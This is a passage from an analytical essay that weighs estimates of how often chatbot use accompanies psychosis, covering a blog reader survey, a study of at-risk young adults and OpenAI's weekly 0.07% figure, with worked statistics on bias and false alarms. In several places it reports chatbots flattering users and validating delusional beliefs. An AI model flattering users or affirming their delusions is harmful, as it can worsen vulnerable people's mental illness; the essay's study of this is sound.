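where *δ* is the average number of contacts of affected people divided by the average for everyone else, and *τ* is the share of those contacts who would report them. Suppose that people who become delusional while using a chatbot have half as many contacts as others, and that half of those contacts notice. Then *δ* × *τ* is 0.25, and the true number is four times the basic estimate.

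Other errors make the estimate too high. Laga and colleagues report that respondents tend to overcount small groups, and Feehan and Salganik warn that some will report people who don't have the condition. When a condition is rare, even a few such mistakes can greatly inflate the estimate. If one person in 10,000 has it and everyone who knows them notices, but respondents also mislabel one healthy person in 5,000, two-thirds of the reported cases are false.

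### From 77 cases to 1 in 8,000

Readers who know of a case may be more likely to take a survey about it. To limit this selection effect, Alexander kept the subject secret. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 395*, he asked readers to decide whether to take a survey before they clicked on it, and then to finish it whether or not it seemed relevant to them. He admitted that some selection was still possible, since bored readers could close the page. If readers who knew of a case were twice as likely to finish, the true rate would be about half his estimate.

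Alexander defined people "close to you" as the respondent, family, co-workers and the respondent's 100 closest friends. He assumed that family and co-workers averaged 50 people, making 150 in all. About 1.7% of respondents said yes, and a few knew of more than one case, for a total of 77 cases.

4,156 × 150 = 623,400 close contacts

77 / 623,400 = about 1 in 8,100

Alexander gives this as 1 in 8,000 and rounds it to 1 in 10,000. He treats it as a yearly incidence because chatbots had "only been popular for a year or so". But ChatGPT had been available for almost three years by then, and a reader could have reported a friend's breakdown from 2023. If the cases were spread evenly over that period, the yearly rate would be about 1 in 22,000. It was probably higher in 2025, when chatbot use and reports of harm were growing.

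The rate also covers everyone in the respondents' circles, including people who had never used a chatbot. One reader commented that none of their friends and acquaintances had used ChatGPT, and suggested the survey should have asked about this. If half of the 623,400 contacts were users, the rate among users would be about 1 in 4,000.

### Michaels and identical twins

Alexander checked his assumption of 150 contacts by also asking how many people close to the respondents were named Michael or had an identical twin. The answers implied that 1.2% of people in the United States are called Michael, compared with a true figure of 1.3%, and that 0.3% of people have an identical twin, compared with 0.4%.

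These results are good evidence that respondents had about 150 people in mind. Working backwards from the Michaels gives an average circle of 138, and from the twins about 110, although rounding makes the twin figure very rough. While the survey was still open, a respondent complained on Astral Codex Ten that one of the words was too English and that it was hard to tell which of two variants of a trait people had. The respondent was vague to protect the secret, but apparently meant the name Michael and the distinction between identical and fraternal twins. The name probably had little effect on the results, because about three-quarters of the blog's readers live in English-speaking countries. Uncertainty about which twins are identical may explain some of the shortfall in twins.

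However, a friend's name is much easier to report than a friend's psychosis. Almost everyone knows their friends' names, which stay the same for years and carry no stigma. A psychosis may have started last month, and the person may be hiding it. Even friends who know what the person believes may disagree about whether those beliefs are psychotic, eccentric or correct. The Michael check therefore tests how many people respondents counted as close, but not how often they would have heard about a breakdown among those people.

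Several readers thought they would have missed most cases among the people they knew. One, who had reported no cases in the survey, commented on Astral Codex Ten that there were probably fewer than 30 people whose psychosis they would have heard about. If this were true of every respondent, the 77 cases would have come from about 125,000 people, a rate of 1 in 1,600. Another reader knew nothing about the past year in the lives of perhaps half of their 100 closest friends, and guessed that the true rate was two to four times Alexander's estimate. Others pointed out that someone who talks mainly to a chatbot is likely to have few friends who could report the problem, which is why Feehan and Salganik include *δ*.

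Gossip has the opposite effect. A story about a chatbot convincing someone that he is a prophet spreads further than news of his new job, so a respondent might report him even if he was only their 180th closest acquaintance. One reader made roughly this argument against the idea that respondents would hear about only 30 people.

### What the respondents described

Alexander also asked for descriptions of the cases. He found 66 clear enough to classify and set aside six that did not seem psychotic, such as people who treated a chatbot as a romantic partner. He sorted the other 60 into four groups.

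| Group | Cases | How Alexander decided |
|---|---|---|
| Already psychotic before using AI | 19 | The respondent mentioned an earlier diagnosis of schizophrenia, bipolar disorder or another psychotic illness |
| Major risk factors | 19 | The respondent mentioned earlier problems, such as drugs that can cause psychosis, post-traumatic stress disorder or an obsession with conspiracy theories |
| Odd beliefs, no clear psychosis | 16 | No earlier problems mentioned; the person had, for example, taken up crank mathematics or decided that the AI had "awoken", but otherwise lived mostly normally |
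| Newly and fully psychotic | 6 | No earlier problems mentioned, and the person now seemed clinically psychotic |

Alexander's strict definition covers only the last group. Six is a tenth of 60, so he took a tenth of 1 in 10,000 and got 1 in 100,000 a year. Dividing the six cases directly by the 623,400 contacts gives almost the same rate, 1 in 104,000.

Some of the six may have had a history that their friends didn't know about or didn't mention, because Alexander relied on what respondents chose to report. The form for relatives and friends in the King's College London study had the same weakness, and it recorded far fewer earlier diagnoses than people's own accounts did. If Alexander's respondents left out as much, several of the six could belong in one of the first two groups.

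The strict definition may also leave out too many cases. Alexander sorted the 19 people with risk factors by their history, and in describing the group he does not say how many became fully psychotic. If all of them did, the survey found 25 new cases of psychosis instead of six, a rate of 1 in 25,000. A man with post-traumatic stress disorder who becomes psychotic for the first time is a new case by normal clinical standards, and we cannot tell from his earlier disorder whether the chatbot contributed.

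### How far the estimates move

The table shows how both estimates change if respondents' circles are larger or smaller, or if respondents learn of only one in four of the cases in their circle.

| Contacts per respondent | All 77 cases, if all noticed | All 77 cases, if one in four noticed | The 6 strict cases, if all noticed | The 6 strict cases, if one in four noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 52,000 | 1 in 13,000 |
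| 150 | 1 in 8,100 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 104,000 | 1 in 26,000 |
| 300 | 1 in 16,200 | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 208,000 | 1 in 52,000 |

The Michael check makes the rows for 75 and 300 fairly unlikely, but it doesn't help choose between the columns. Friends probably notice full-blown psychosis more easily than a new theory of physics, so the share they notice may also differ between the loose and the strict cases.

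Chance also adds uncertainty. The 95% interval for the loose count of 77 is 61 to 96, or a rate of 1 in 10,300 to 1 in 6,500 if each respondent has 150 contacts and notices every case. For the strict count of six, the interval is about 2 to 13, or 1 in 283,000 to 1 in 48,000 under the same assumptions. The loose estimate is therefore a fairly precise summary of what respondents reported, but chance alone could make the strict one wrong by a factor of two or more.

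Both intervals are too narrow because they assume that cases are independent and evenly spread. Laga and colleagues write that the number of homeless people respondents know varies far more from one respondent to the next than the number of people they know named Stephanie. Cases of chatbot psychosis may cluster in the same way, for example among people who work with software.

Some respondents also know each other. One reader later found out that a friend had reported the same case. Alexander thought overlap was unlikely to matter much, because his readers live all over the world. Other readers pointed out that overlapping circles also count healthy people twice, so overlap shouldn't bias the estimate. That is correct unless stories of psychosis spread beyond the circles people were supposed to count. But overlap does make the estimate less precise. If every case had been reported twice,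 the 77 reports would describe only 38 or 39 people, and the interval would be about 40% wider.

### How many cases would occur anyway

One commenter asked how many people in the sample would newly develop psychosis even if chatbots had no effect. At the pooled rate from Jongsma and colleagues, 623,400 people would have about 166 first episodes of psychosis a year, more than twice the 77 cases of all kinds that respondents linked to AI.

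The six strict cases are less than 4% of those 166 expected episodes. If respondents noticed only a quarter of first episodes, they would know of about 41, and six would be 15% of them. By 2025, it would not have been surprising if that share of people were conspicuously using a chatbot when they fell ill. All six cases could therefore be coincidences, or a chatbot could have caused all six. The survey can't distinguish these possibilities because Alexander did not ask about breakdowns unrelated to AI and so had no comparison group.

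The loose figure is even further from a count of excess harm. It includes people who already had a psychotic illness, who may have been about to relapse, and people with strange beliefs who may never have been psychotic. Another commenter calculated from Alexander's numbers that chatbots might be increasing psychosis by 50%. The arithmetic is roughly right, because 1 in 8,000 is 12.5 per 100,000, nearly half of the normal 26.6. But the commenter counted all 77 people as new cases of psychosis caused by chatbots, when at least 19 were not new and another 16 were not clearly psychotic. Even if chatbots had caused every case in the strict estimate, they would have raised the normal rate by less than 4%, which would be hard to detect in official records.

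Alexander didn't claim to have measured an excess. He thinks some of these people were already psychotic and others had eccentric tendencies that chatbots brought into the open. He suggests that for a small number, a strange belief led to excitement and lost sleep, which set off a full manic episode.

### Alexander's defence and a better question

Alexander acknowledged that friends would miss some cases and that his readers are richer, better educated and more interested in AI than most people. He guessed that the effects of these differences roughly cancel out. He found no difference between Americans and others. He wrote that he was still willing to use the figure as an "order-of-magnitude estimate", given that nobody else had yet tried to study the condition.

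This is a reasonable defence of the loose figure. The six loose estimates in the table range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 16,200. At any of these rates, a person with 150 close contacts probably knows nobody affected, while a company with 50,000 employees probably has at least one affected employee.

One reader argued that when there are no data, a first estimate is so valuable that an error of a factor of five hardly matters. That is true for learning whether AI psychosis affects one person in 100 or one in a million. A first estimate is less helpful for estimating harm, because an order-of-magnitude estimate of reported cases can't distinguish a small excess from none.

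Alexander published the survey data and invited others to check his work, but nobody seems to have repeated the survey with a different group. The Society of Digital Psychiatry's survey, which JMIR Publications described in 2026, collected the views of mental health professionals, so it doesn't test his result.

Readers suggested adding a question that has a known answer but is as easy to get wrong as the one about AI psychosis. A good choice would be to ask how many people close to the respondent had a first psychotic breakdown in the past year, whether or not a chatbot was involved. If 4,156 respondents reported about 40 instead of the expected 166, they would be noticing roughly a quarter of cases, and Alexander could scale up the chatbot cases to match. Repeating the question every year would also show whether breakdowns overall were becoming more common or only those that people linked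 to chatbots. But with about 40 reports a year, a survey of this size would probably miss any rise smaller than 50%.

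## A survey of young adults at risk of psychosis

In the Astral Codex Ten survey, 38 of the 60 people whom respondents described already had a psychotic illness or another major risk factor. This alone doesn't show that chatbots are dangerous mainly for vulnerable people, because "vulnerable" can mean three different things and most of the evidence doesn't separate them.

A person may have a high baseline risk, meaning they are more likely than others to break down with or without a chatbot, for example because they have just stopped taking an antipsychotic. They may also have high exposure, meaning they use chatbots far more than most people do, perhaps because they live alone and sleep badly. Or they may be sensitive, meaning the same use raises their risk more than it would raise someone else's. Only sensitivity would show that chatbots affect some people more than others. For example,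 two sisters might each talk to a chatbot for two hours every evening, with no effect on one, while the other starts to find hidden messages in its replies.

Many researchers suspect that some people are more sensitive than others to chatbots' psychological effects. Olisaeloka and colleagues, for example, propose that a user's existing vulnerabilities interact with a chatbot's sycophancy and factual errors to produce delusional ideas. Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026), in *An Echo Chamber of One*, cite a similar finding about social media. Frequent users who got their news there held more conspiracy beliefs, but this depended on how inclined they already were to see conspiracies behind events. Nobody seems to have shown such a pattern for chatbots and psychosis. According to *Playing with the dials of belief*, there is still no formal quantitative study of risk factors in the population.

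### Who took part

The best available survey compares young adults with and without early signs of psychosis. *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* (Buck and Maheux, 2026) surveyed 1,003 Americans aged 18 to 25 in July 2025. Buck and Maheux recruited them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and offered $4 for about half an hour. They excluded seven people who answered too little of the psychosis questionnaire and 44 who failed an attention check, which left 952.

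The questionnaire was the brief version of the Prodromal Questionnaire (PQ-B), which is used to screen for the milder symptoms that often precede a first episode of psychosis. Respondents say which of 21 unusual experiences they have had and rate how much each one distresses them, from 1 to 5. The distress score is the sum of those ratings. Buck and Maheux counted anyone with a score of 20 or more as being at elevated risk. Someone could reach that score with four experiences rated 5 or ten rated 2. The cut-off was reached by 267 people (28%).

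A high score means a clinician who examined the person would be more likely than usual to find a high risk of psychosis, but it isn't a diagnosis. A group of 952 people would have about 0.4 first episodes a year at the rate the EU-GEI study found for people aged 18 to 24. Even if all of those episodes occurred among the 267, only about one in 630 of them would become psychotic in the next year. The survey therefore provides a lot of information about young people with odd and upsetting experiences, but much less about people who are about to fall ill.

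### More frequent use, but not longer sessions

Similar shares of the two groups had ever used generative AI, with 241 of the 267 people at elevated risk (90%) and 605 of the other 685 (88%) having done so. The table covers only these 846 users. The paper's abstract wrongly describes all 952 respondents as users.

| | Low risk (605) | Elevated risk (241) | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
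| Uses a chatbot several times a day | 9.9% | 22.0% | 2.56 (1.71–3.83) |
| Used one on the day of the survey | 30.5% | 42.7% | 1.70 (1.25–2.32) |
| Starts six or more conversations a day | 9.5% | 18.0% | 2.10 (1.36–3.25) |
| Typical session over 30 minutes | 10.4% | 13.3% | 1.32 (0.84–2.08) |
| Sees AI as a therapist | 22.0% | 46.5% | 3.08 (2.24–4.24) |
| Sees AI as a friend | 28.9% | 50.6% | 2.52 (1.85–3.43) |
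| Sees AI as a companion | 33.4% | 46.9% | 1.76 (1.30–2.39) |
| Sees AI as a romantic partner | 2.6% | 6.6% | 2.62 (1.29–5.32) |
| Sees AI as a sexual partner | 3.1% | 2.9% | 0.92 (0.38–2.22) |

People at elevated risk were a little over twice as likely to use a chatbot several times a day. Most people at elevated risk didn't use one that often, and 60 of the 113 people who did were at low risk. The abstract also lists use for more than 30 minutes as a difference between the groups, but the confidence interval for session length runs from 0.84 to 2.08, so chance could explain that difference. Thirty minutes is also too low a threshold to identify users like those in the news stories, who talk to a chatbot until dawn.

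The elevated-risk group's reasons for using chatbots also differed. Psychosis scores correlated most strongly with seeking emotional support (*r* = 0.33), then with romantic or sexual role-play (0.23), automating tasks (0.15) and learning (0.14). Psychosis scores account for about a tenth of the variation in how much people used chatbots for support (0.33² ≈ 0.11). Buck and Maheux think the correlations were all positive probably because people with higher scores are more interested in chatbots generally.

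All of this is evidence of higher exposure, but it doesn't show the cause, because Buck and Maheux asked all their questions at one time. Distressing experiences may lead people to chatbots, heavy use may worsen the experiences, or something else may increase both. For example, a student who has dropped out and no longer sees her friends has more reason to be distressed and more free time. The odds ratios come from the raw counts, with no adjustment for circumstances like hers.

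### Agreeing that AI reveals secrets

Buck and Maheux also wrote 16 statements about AI, based on common types of delusion, and counted "agree" or "strongly agree" as endorsement. Between 13.3% and 30.7% of the elevated-risk group endorsed each statement, compared with 2.8% to 14.7% of the low-risk group. These percentages are for single statements, so they don't show what share of people had delusions.

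The statement that both groups endorsed most often was that AI is basically a bid for world control by the powerful. A mentally healthy person who dislikes technology billionaires could agree with that. Agreement with "AI provides me facts about how others are working to harm me" is harder to explain that way, and 17.0% of the elevated-risk group endorsed it, compared with 3.1% of the others. The average person at elevated risk still leaned towards disagreement, scoring about 2.3 per statement on a scale where 1 is strong disagreement and 3 is neutral.

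The scale is new, and Buck and Maheux did not check it against clinical interviews. Mehta and colleagues note that delusional beliefs are fairly common in the general population, and that clinical delusions differ in how firmly a person holds them and how much they preoccupy and distress the person. The new scale asks only about agreement. Buck and Maheux acknowledge that it might also overlap with the PQ-B, and it probably does, since a person who feels watched could report the feeling on both. Some of the correlation between the two scores (*r* = 0.40) would then come from asking similar questions twice.

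Careless answers can badly distort results when few people endorse a statement. In the elevated-risk group, the least endorsed statement had 32 endorsements. If 25 people had clicked "agree" on every statement, they would have been placed in that group and supplied most of those 32. The attention checks should have caught some of them. Only seven people at elevated risk said yes to the question about sexual partners, so at most seven can have said yes to everything, which is some reassurance. But that question had a different format, and people may answer a long agreement scale more carelessly.

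Self-selection affects the percentages more than the comparison between risk groups, because people in both groups who earn money on a survey website probably use more online tools than their peers. The comparison would be misleading if distressed people who liked chatbots were especially keen to take part.

### If chatbots harmed everyone equally

The combination of higher exposure and higher baseline risk can look much like sensitivity. In a hypothetical population of a million chatbot users, 2% have a yearly psychosis risk of 1,000 per 100,000 and the rest have a risk of 10 per 100,000. The average is about 30 per 100,000, close to the real pooled rate. The table shows the number of cases in a year under four assumptions.

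| Effect of chatbot use | Cases in the high-risk 2% | Cases in the other 98% | Share in the high-risk 2% | Cases caused by chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 98 | 67% | 0 |
| Multiplies everyone's risk by 1.5 | 300 | 147 | 67% | 149 |
| Multiplies risk by 1.5 in the high-risk 2% only | 300 | 98 | 75% | 100 |
| Multiplies risk by 1.5 in the other 98% only | 200 | 147 | 58% | 49 |

In the first two rows, two-thirds of the patients come from the high-risk group, although chatbots cause no cases in one row and 149 in the other. Two-thirds of those 149 are also in the high-risk group, but the other 49 are people with no particular warning signs. So even when most patients had prior problems, chatbots may still have caused some of the cases, and people without prior problems may still be at risk.

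Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist who also tests language models for safety, described 12 of his hospital patients with recent psychosis that chatbots had made worse. Slow Boring's *Chatbots may not be causing psychosis, but they’re probably making it worse* quotes him as saying, "A.I. isn't causing psychosis. People come in with vulnerabilities." Many of the 12 had a mental illness, used drugs, or were pregnant or fighting an infection. Sakata may be right about these patients, and he does think AI makes psychosis more severe. But their vulnerabilities don't show that AI isn't causing psychosis, since most patients would have vulnerabilities in every row of the table.

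The second row also shows that "sensitive" can mean two things. In that row, chatbots multiply everyone's risk by the same amount, but they add 500 cases per 100,000 people in the high-risk group and only five per 100,000 among the rest. Doctors should use the extra cases to decide whom to warn, while researchers should compare the multipliers to find out whether chatbots act differently on some minds.

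Buck and Maheux found that 22.0% of the elevated-risk group used a chatbot several times a day, compared with 9.9% of the rest. If those proportions applied here and chatbots had no effect on psychosis, frequent users would have about 53 cases per 100,000 and everyone else about 27, so frequent use would appear to double the risk. The survey's elevated-risk group was much larger than the 2% assumed here and at much lower risk, so the real distortion could be smaller or larger. Any study that compares heavy users with light ones still needs to account for it.

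### Earlier illness in the different samples

Claims about how many people had already been mentally ill vary widely. According to Irish Tech News, *The Guardian* reported in March 2026 that more than 60% of the Human Line Project's members had no history of mental illness. But Morrin and colleagues found that more than half of the people who wrote about themselves on the project's form had a psychiatric diagnosis. Bergson and colleagues found that nearly all of their patients at Vanderbilt had received psychiatric treatment in the past.

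| Sample | Earlier problem | Share | How it was known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Line members, per *The Guardian* | Any mental illness | Under 40% | Not stated |
| Human Line accounts by relatives and friends (90) | Psychiatric diagnosis | 9% | Some writers mentioned it unasked |
| Human Line accounts by users (95) | Psychiatric diagnosis | 55% | Users' own reports |
| Astral Codex Ten survey (60) | Psychotic illness or major risk factor | 63% | Acquaintances mentioned it |
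| Vanderbilt (28) | Psychiatric hospital stay | 57% | Medical records |
| Vanderbilt (28) | Psychiatric medication | 89% | Medical records |
| Central Denmark (38) | Contact with psychiatric services | 100% | The study covered only patients |

The share depends mostly on the method. It is lowest where nobody asked, higher where people reported on themselves, and highest where researchers started from psychiatric records. *The Guardian*'s figure may have the same weakness as the relatives' accounts.

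The users' own 55% is probably the most informative figure for people outside hospital, but it has to be compared with the rate of psychiatric diagnosis among similar adults, which would include common conditions such as depression. If a quarter of similar adults have had a diagnosis, the odds of having had one were 3.6 times as high among these users, and if half have, the odds were 1.2 times as high. Either ratio could reflect baseline risk, exposure, sensitivity or a greater willingness to fill in the form.

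The Vanderbilt study does have comparison groups. The 28 patients whose psychosis had worsened were about as likely to have taken medication in the past as patients with neutral chatbot use (94%) and those with delusions about AI but no documented use (86%). None of the differences in past treatment, hospital stays or suicide attempts was statistically significant. So among patients who already have a psychotic disorder, a history of treatment doesn't seem to distinguish those whom chatbots harm, although the study could easily have missed a moderate difference with groups this small.

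Researchers quoted by Managed Healthcare Executive (2025) acknowledged that it was impossible to tell which of the people in the cases published so far had earlier risk factors for psychosis.

### Sleep, isolation, drugs and diagnoses

Sleep loss is the most plausible individual risk factor. Ms. A, the man who took mushrooms and the 13-year-old girl in London all slept very little around the time they fell ill, and chatbots are available all night. There is little data, however. Only 15.7% of the Human Line accounts mention lost sleep, which is surely too low because the form for relatives didn't ask about it. Au Yeung and colleagues call the reported link between hallucinations, escalating use and sleep deprivation anecdotal. No study has compared the sleep of chatbot users before they became psychotic with that of similar users who stayed well.

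The Human Line accounts often mention isolation, but more as something that happened during chatbot use than before it. The psychiatrist Stephan Taylor told Gavin, in *AI and psychosis*, that he worries most about lonely young people whose only friend is a chatbot, though he had not yet treated anyone whose psychosis a chatbot had triggered. Buck and Maheux's results on emotional support fit his concern, but they did not report loneliness itself.

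The evidence on drugs comes from a few patients. *Playing with the dials of belief* lists early cases among people who took prescribed amphetamines, people with Parkinson's disease who took drugs that mimic dopamine, and people who misused other substances. It suggests that stimulants increase arousal and the pull of rewards, which would make a flattering chatbot harder to stop using. That would be sensitivity, but according to the paper, differences in online habits and baseline risk probably confound the pattern. At Vanderbilt, only one of the 28 patients had a diagnosis of substance-induced psychosis. Cannabis is a well-known risk factor for psychosis in general, but neither the Vanderbilt study nor the Human Line study reports how many people used it.

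People with attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) could be common among the accounts sent to the Human Line Project simply because they use chatbots a lot. Of the people who wrote to the project about themselves, 22% had a neurodevelopmental diagnosis, a category that includes ADHD and autism. Some of them presumably took stimulants, but Nagata and colleagues cite interviews in which people with ADHD describe frequently using generative AI to start tasks, plan and manage their emotions.

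The case for treating bipolar disorder as a risk factor rests more on reasoning than on evidence. Østergaard says in Aarhus University's statement on the Danish study that chatbot use is risky for people with a severe mental illness such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. At Vanderbilt, seven of the 28 patients whose psychosis had worsened had bipolar disorder with psychotic features, compared with three of the 28 with delusions about AI and no documented chatbot use. Chance would produce a gap at least that large about 30% of the time. Nagata and colleagues found little research on bipolar disorder and chatbots in adolescents. Østergaard's warning is still sensible, because even if chatbots multiply everyone's risk equally, the risk rises most for people whose baseline risk is high.

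Early psychosis has the best evidence of any of these factors, mainly because first episodes at Vanderbilt were more common among patients whose psychosis a chatbot had worsened than among those who had used one without harm. Julia Sheffield told Psychiatric News that generative AI could worsen psychosis in people who are at high risk or in its early stages. Her explanation is that such people are trying to make sense of confusing experiences. This fits Buck and Maheux's finding that 24% of their elevated-risk group said AI helped them understand secret messages meant only for them. Her explanation would account equally well for these people using chatbots more and for their being more easily harmed by them.

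### Following people over time

A study that follows the same people over time can at least show which came first. Two such studies, neither about psychosis, found associations in opposite directions. Nagata and colleagues describe one of Chinese adolescents, in which anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health later. The distressed teenagers turned to AI for escape and social connection. Similar reverse causation could explain Buck and Maheux's results. In the other study, which Buck and Maheux cite, Folk and Dunn (2025) found that turning to AI for companionship predicted greater loneliness four months later.

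Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, describe what a better study would record. After a conversation, researchers would ask people how sure they feel of their beliefs, whether they would consider contrary evidence, how agitated they are and how strongly they want to continue, then track their sleep that night and their behaviour afterwards. Patients could also donate their transcripts and let researchers link them to hospital admissions, changes of medication and self-harm. Transcripts alone aren't enough because two people can type similar words in very different states of mind.

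Even with good measurements, psychosis is too rare for most follow-up studies to test sensitivity. In the invented population of a million, about 97,000 of the lower-risk people would use a chatbot several times a day. They would have about 10 first episodes in a year if frequent use had no effect and 15 if it multiplied their risk by 1.5. Chance could easily produce a difference of five, so a study that followed a million people for a year couldn't show whether chatbots had harmed those with no warning signs.

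A short experiment could test sensitivity more directly with far fewer people. Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues suggest supervised comparisons of chatbots with different levels of sycophancy. Researchers could recruit people with high and low PQ-B scores and randomly assign half of each group to a more flattering version. If flattery made the high scorers 10 points more certain of an odd belief on a 100-point scale, and the low scorers only two, that would be direct evidence that high scorers are more sensitive to it. The volunteers would have to be well enough for an ethics committee to approve the study, and a small change in certainty after half an hour may be a poor guide to the effects of six weeks of chatbot use and poor sleep.

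## OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly users show signs of psychosis or mania

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week, or about one in 1,400, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A survey of a thousand people includes hardly anyone who is becoming psychotic, but OpenAI had more than 800 million weekly users that month and can search what they type for signs of illness. The post also covers suicide and emotional attachment.

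| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% (explicit signs only) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs, including suicidal thoughts) |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

One person can show several kinds of sign, so adding up the user figures would count some people more than once. Between 0.15% and 0.37% of users fell into at least one category. OpenAI's heightened attachment category covers users who seem attached to the chatbot at the expense of their relationships, well-being or obligations. Such attachment isn't an illness.

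The figures for psychosis and mania also allow a rough estimate of how many worrying messages each flagged user sent. If 0.07% of users sent worrying messages, and those made up 0.01% of all messages, each flagged user sent on average about one worrying message for every seven messages of any kind from an average user. If the average user sends 25 messages a week, that is three or four worrying messages per flagged user, or anywhere from two to six allowing for rounding. The 19 people in the chat-log study by Moore and colleagues averaged more than 20,000 messages each, counting both sides of the conversation. Most of the people behind the 0.07% are probably not in a spiral of that kind, although a few users with hundreds of worrying messages and many with only one would produce the same average.

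### How OpenAI made the estimate

OpenAI wrote a detailed guide, which it calls a taxonomy, for each kind of sensitive conversation. Each taxonomy describes what such conversations look like and which ChatGPT replies are good or bad. The mental health taxonomy covers signs of serious conditions such as psychosis and mania, as well as "less severe signals, such as isolated ...".

OpenAI does not say whether an isolated delusion counts towards the 0.07%. If it does, the figure could include a man who works and sleeps as usual but is sure that his neighbour rearranges the bins to send him messages. Other cases would be easy to miss. Any psychiatrist would notice the symptoms in OpenAI's sample conversation, in which a terrified user writes that aircraft are stealing his thoughts and inserting new ones. But James, who secretly bought computer equipment to rescue ChatGPT from OpenAI, may have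 typed many messages that looked like ordinary requests for technical help.

More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners wrote ideal replies, rated ChatGPT's actual ones and advised on OpenAI's approach. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies and agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. They were judging the chatbot's replies, not whether users were ill, so their agreement doesn't measure the accuracy of the 0.07% estimate. The agreement is also not especially high, since two raters who each approved half of the replies at random would agree 50% of the time.

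*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that OpenAI's safety team got the 0.07% by analysing a statistical sample of conversations after the release of GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI did not give the sample size in its post. In a random sample of 10,000 users, about seven would show signs of psychosis or mania, and the 95% interval would run from 0.03% to 0.14%. With 100,000 users, it would run from 0.055% to 0.088%. OpenAI could easily have used a much larger sample, so chance is probably not the main source of error.

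The post also contains no breakdown by age, country or hours of use, and no count of how many flagged users had shown the same signs a week earlier. Most importantly, it omits the error rates of the system that flagged these users.

### Precision, recall and false alarms

Suppose 50 people in a crowd of 1,000 are carrying knives, and a metal detector stops 100 people, 40 of whom have one. The detector's precision is the share of the people it stops who have a knife, here 40%. Its recall is the share of people with knives that it stops, here 80%. Its specificity is the share of people without knives that it lets through, here 890 out of 950, or about 94%. A more sensitive setting would catch some of the ten knives it missed but also stop more people who are only carrying keys.

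OpenAI says in a footnote that, to get useful recall, "we have to tolerate some false positives". It adds that if a disease affects one person in 10,000, even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

The same arithmetic could apply to the 0.07%. Suppose that only 0.01% of weekly users actually show signs of psychosis or mania, and that the system has 90% recall. Out of a million users, 100 show signs and the system finds 90 of them. If its specificity is 99.94%, it also wrongly flags about 600 of the other 999,900. In total it flags about 690 people, or 0.07%, and only 13% of them actually show signs. The other 87% might include a novelist writing dialogue for a psychotic character, a nursing student revising for an exam, and a mother asking about her son's strange beliefs.

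The true share could also be much higher than 0.07%. OpenAI would flag 700 users in a million in all three rows of this table.

| True share | Users with real signs | Recall | Specificity | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 100 | 90% | 99.939% | 90 | 610 | 13% |
| 0.05% | 500 | 90% | 99.975% | 450 | 250 | 64% |
| 0.40% | 4,000 | 15% | 99.990% | 600 | 100 | 86% |

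Among 800 million users, the true number showing signs in a week would be 80,000 in the top row of the table and 3.2 million in the bottom row.

If OpenAI knows its error rates, it can correct the flagged share:

true share = (*f* − *e*) / (*r* − *e*)

Here *f* is the flagged share, *r* is the recall, and *e* is the false-alarm rate, which is 1 minus the specificity. With 90% recall and a flagged share of 0.07%, the true share is 0.022% if the false-alarm rate is 0.05%, 0.011% if it is 0.06%, and zero if it is 0.07%. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can greatly change the figures because these conversations are so uncommon.

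It is unknown whether OpenAI corrected the 0.07% for false alarms. The figure may be the raw share of users that the system flagged, or staff may have first read the flagged conversations and removed the false alarms.

Checking precision would take fairly little work. If clinicians read 100 flagged users' conversations and found real signs in 13, OpenAI would know that most of its flags were wrong. Recall is harder to check because the missed users are scattered among everyone else. If the true share were 0.01%, as in the top row, reviewers would have to read the conversations of about 100,000 unflagged users to find one missed case. But if it were 0.40%, about one unflagged user in 300 would be a missed case, and reading 3,000 users' conversations would turn up around ten. A review of that size could therefore rule out the highest estimate, even if it couldn't measure recall precisely.

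Human readers would make mistakes too. The paired clinicians who read the Human Line accounts agreed only 71% of the time on whether an account described delusions, and a reader may learn less from a few typed messages than from an account written to explain what went wrong. A clinician who reads a user's claim to be in contact with angels also doesn't know whether the user's church would find it strange.

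Users who send more messages are also more likely to be flagged by mistake. If the system wrongly flags one ordinary message in 100,000, a person who sends 20 messages a week has a 0.02% chance of a false alarm that week, and a person who sends 2,000 has a 2% chance. The heavier user would be about a hundred times as likely to be wrongly counted as psychotic, even if both were equally healthy. OpenAI would have to allow for this before using its data to show that heavy use is dangerous.

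### Why 52 weeks do not make a year

Someone might try to turn the weekly figure into a yearly one by multiplying it by 52, which gives 3.64% of users. This is right only if OpenAI flags completely different people every week. If it flags the same people in all 52 weeks, the yearly share is still 0.07%. For a stable group of users,

yearly share = 52 × 0.07% / *w*

where *w* is the average number of weeks in which OpenAI flags a person whom it flags at least once.

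| Weeks flagged per person | Share of users flagged in a year | People, out of 800 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.64% | 29 million |
| 4 | 0.91% | 7.3 million |
| 13 | 0.28% | 2.2 million |
| 52 | 0.07% | 560,000 |

The true figure is surely somewhere in between. A manic episode can last for weeks and an untreated psychosis for many months, but an ill person may stop using ChatGPT for a while or talk to it only about things unrelated to their illness. OpenAI could settle the question by counting how many different accounts it flags over a year.

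A yearly count of flagged users could be even less accurate than the weekly one, because false alarms may be briefer than real cases. In the example with 13% precision, suppose that each person with real signs stays flagged for 13 weeks, while each false alarm comes from one stray remark and lasts a week. Out of a million users, the system would correctly flag about 360 people in a year and wrongly flag nearly 32,000, so only about 1% of those flagged would have shown real signs.

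Even a perfect yearly list would include people who were ill before the year began, so it is not comparable with the 266,000 new cases a year expected among a billion users.

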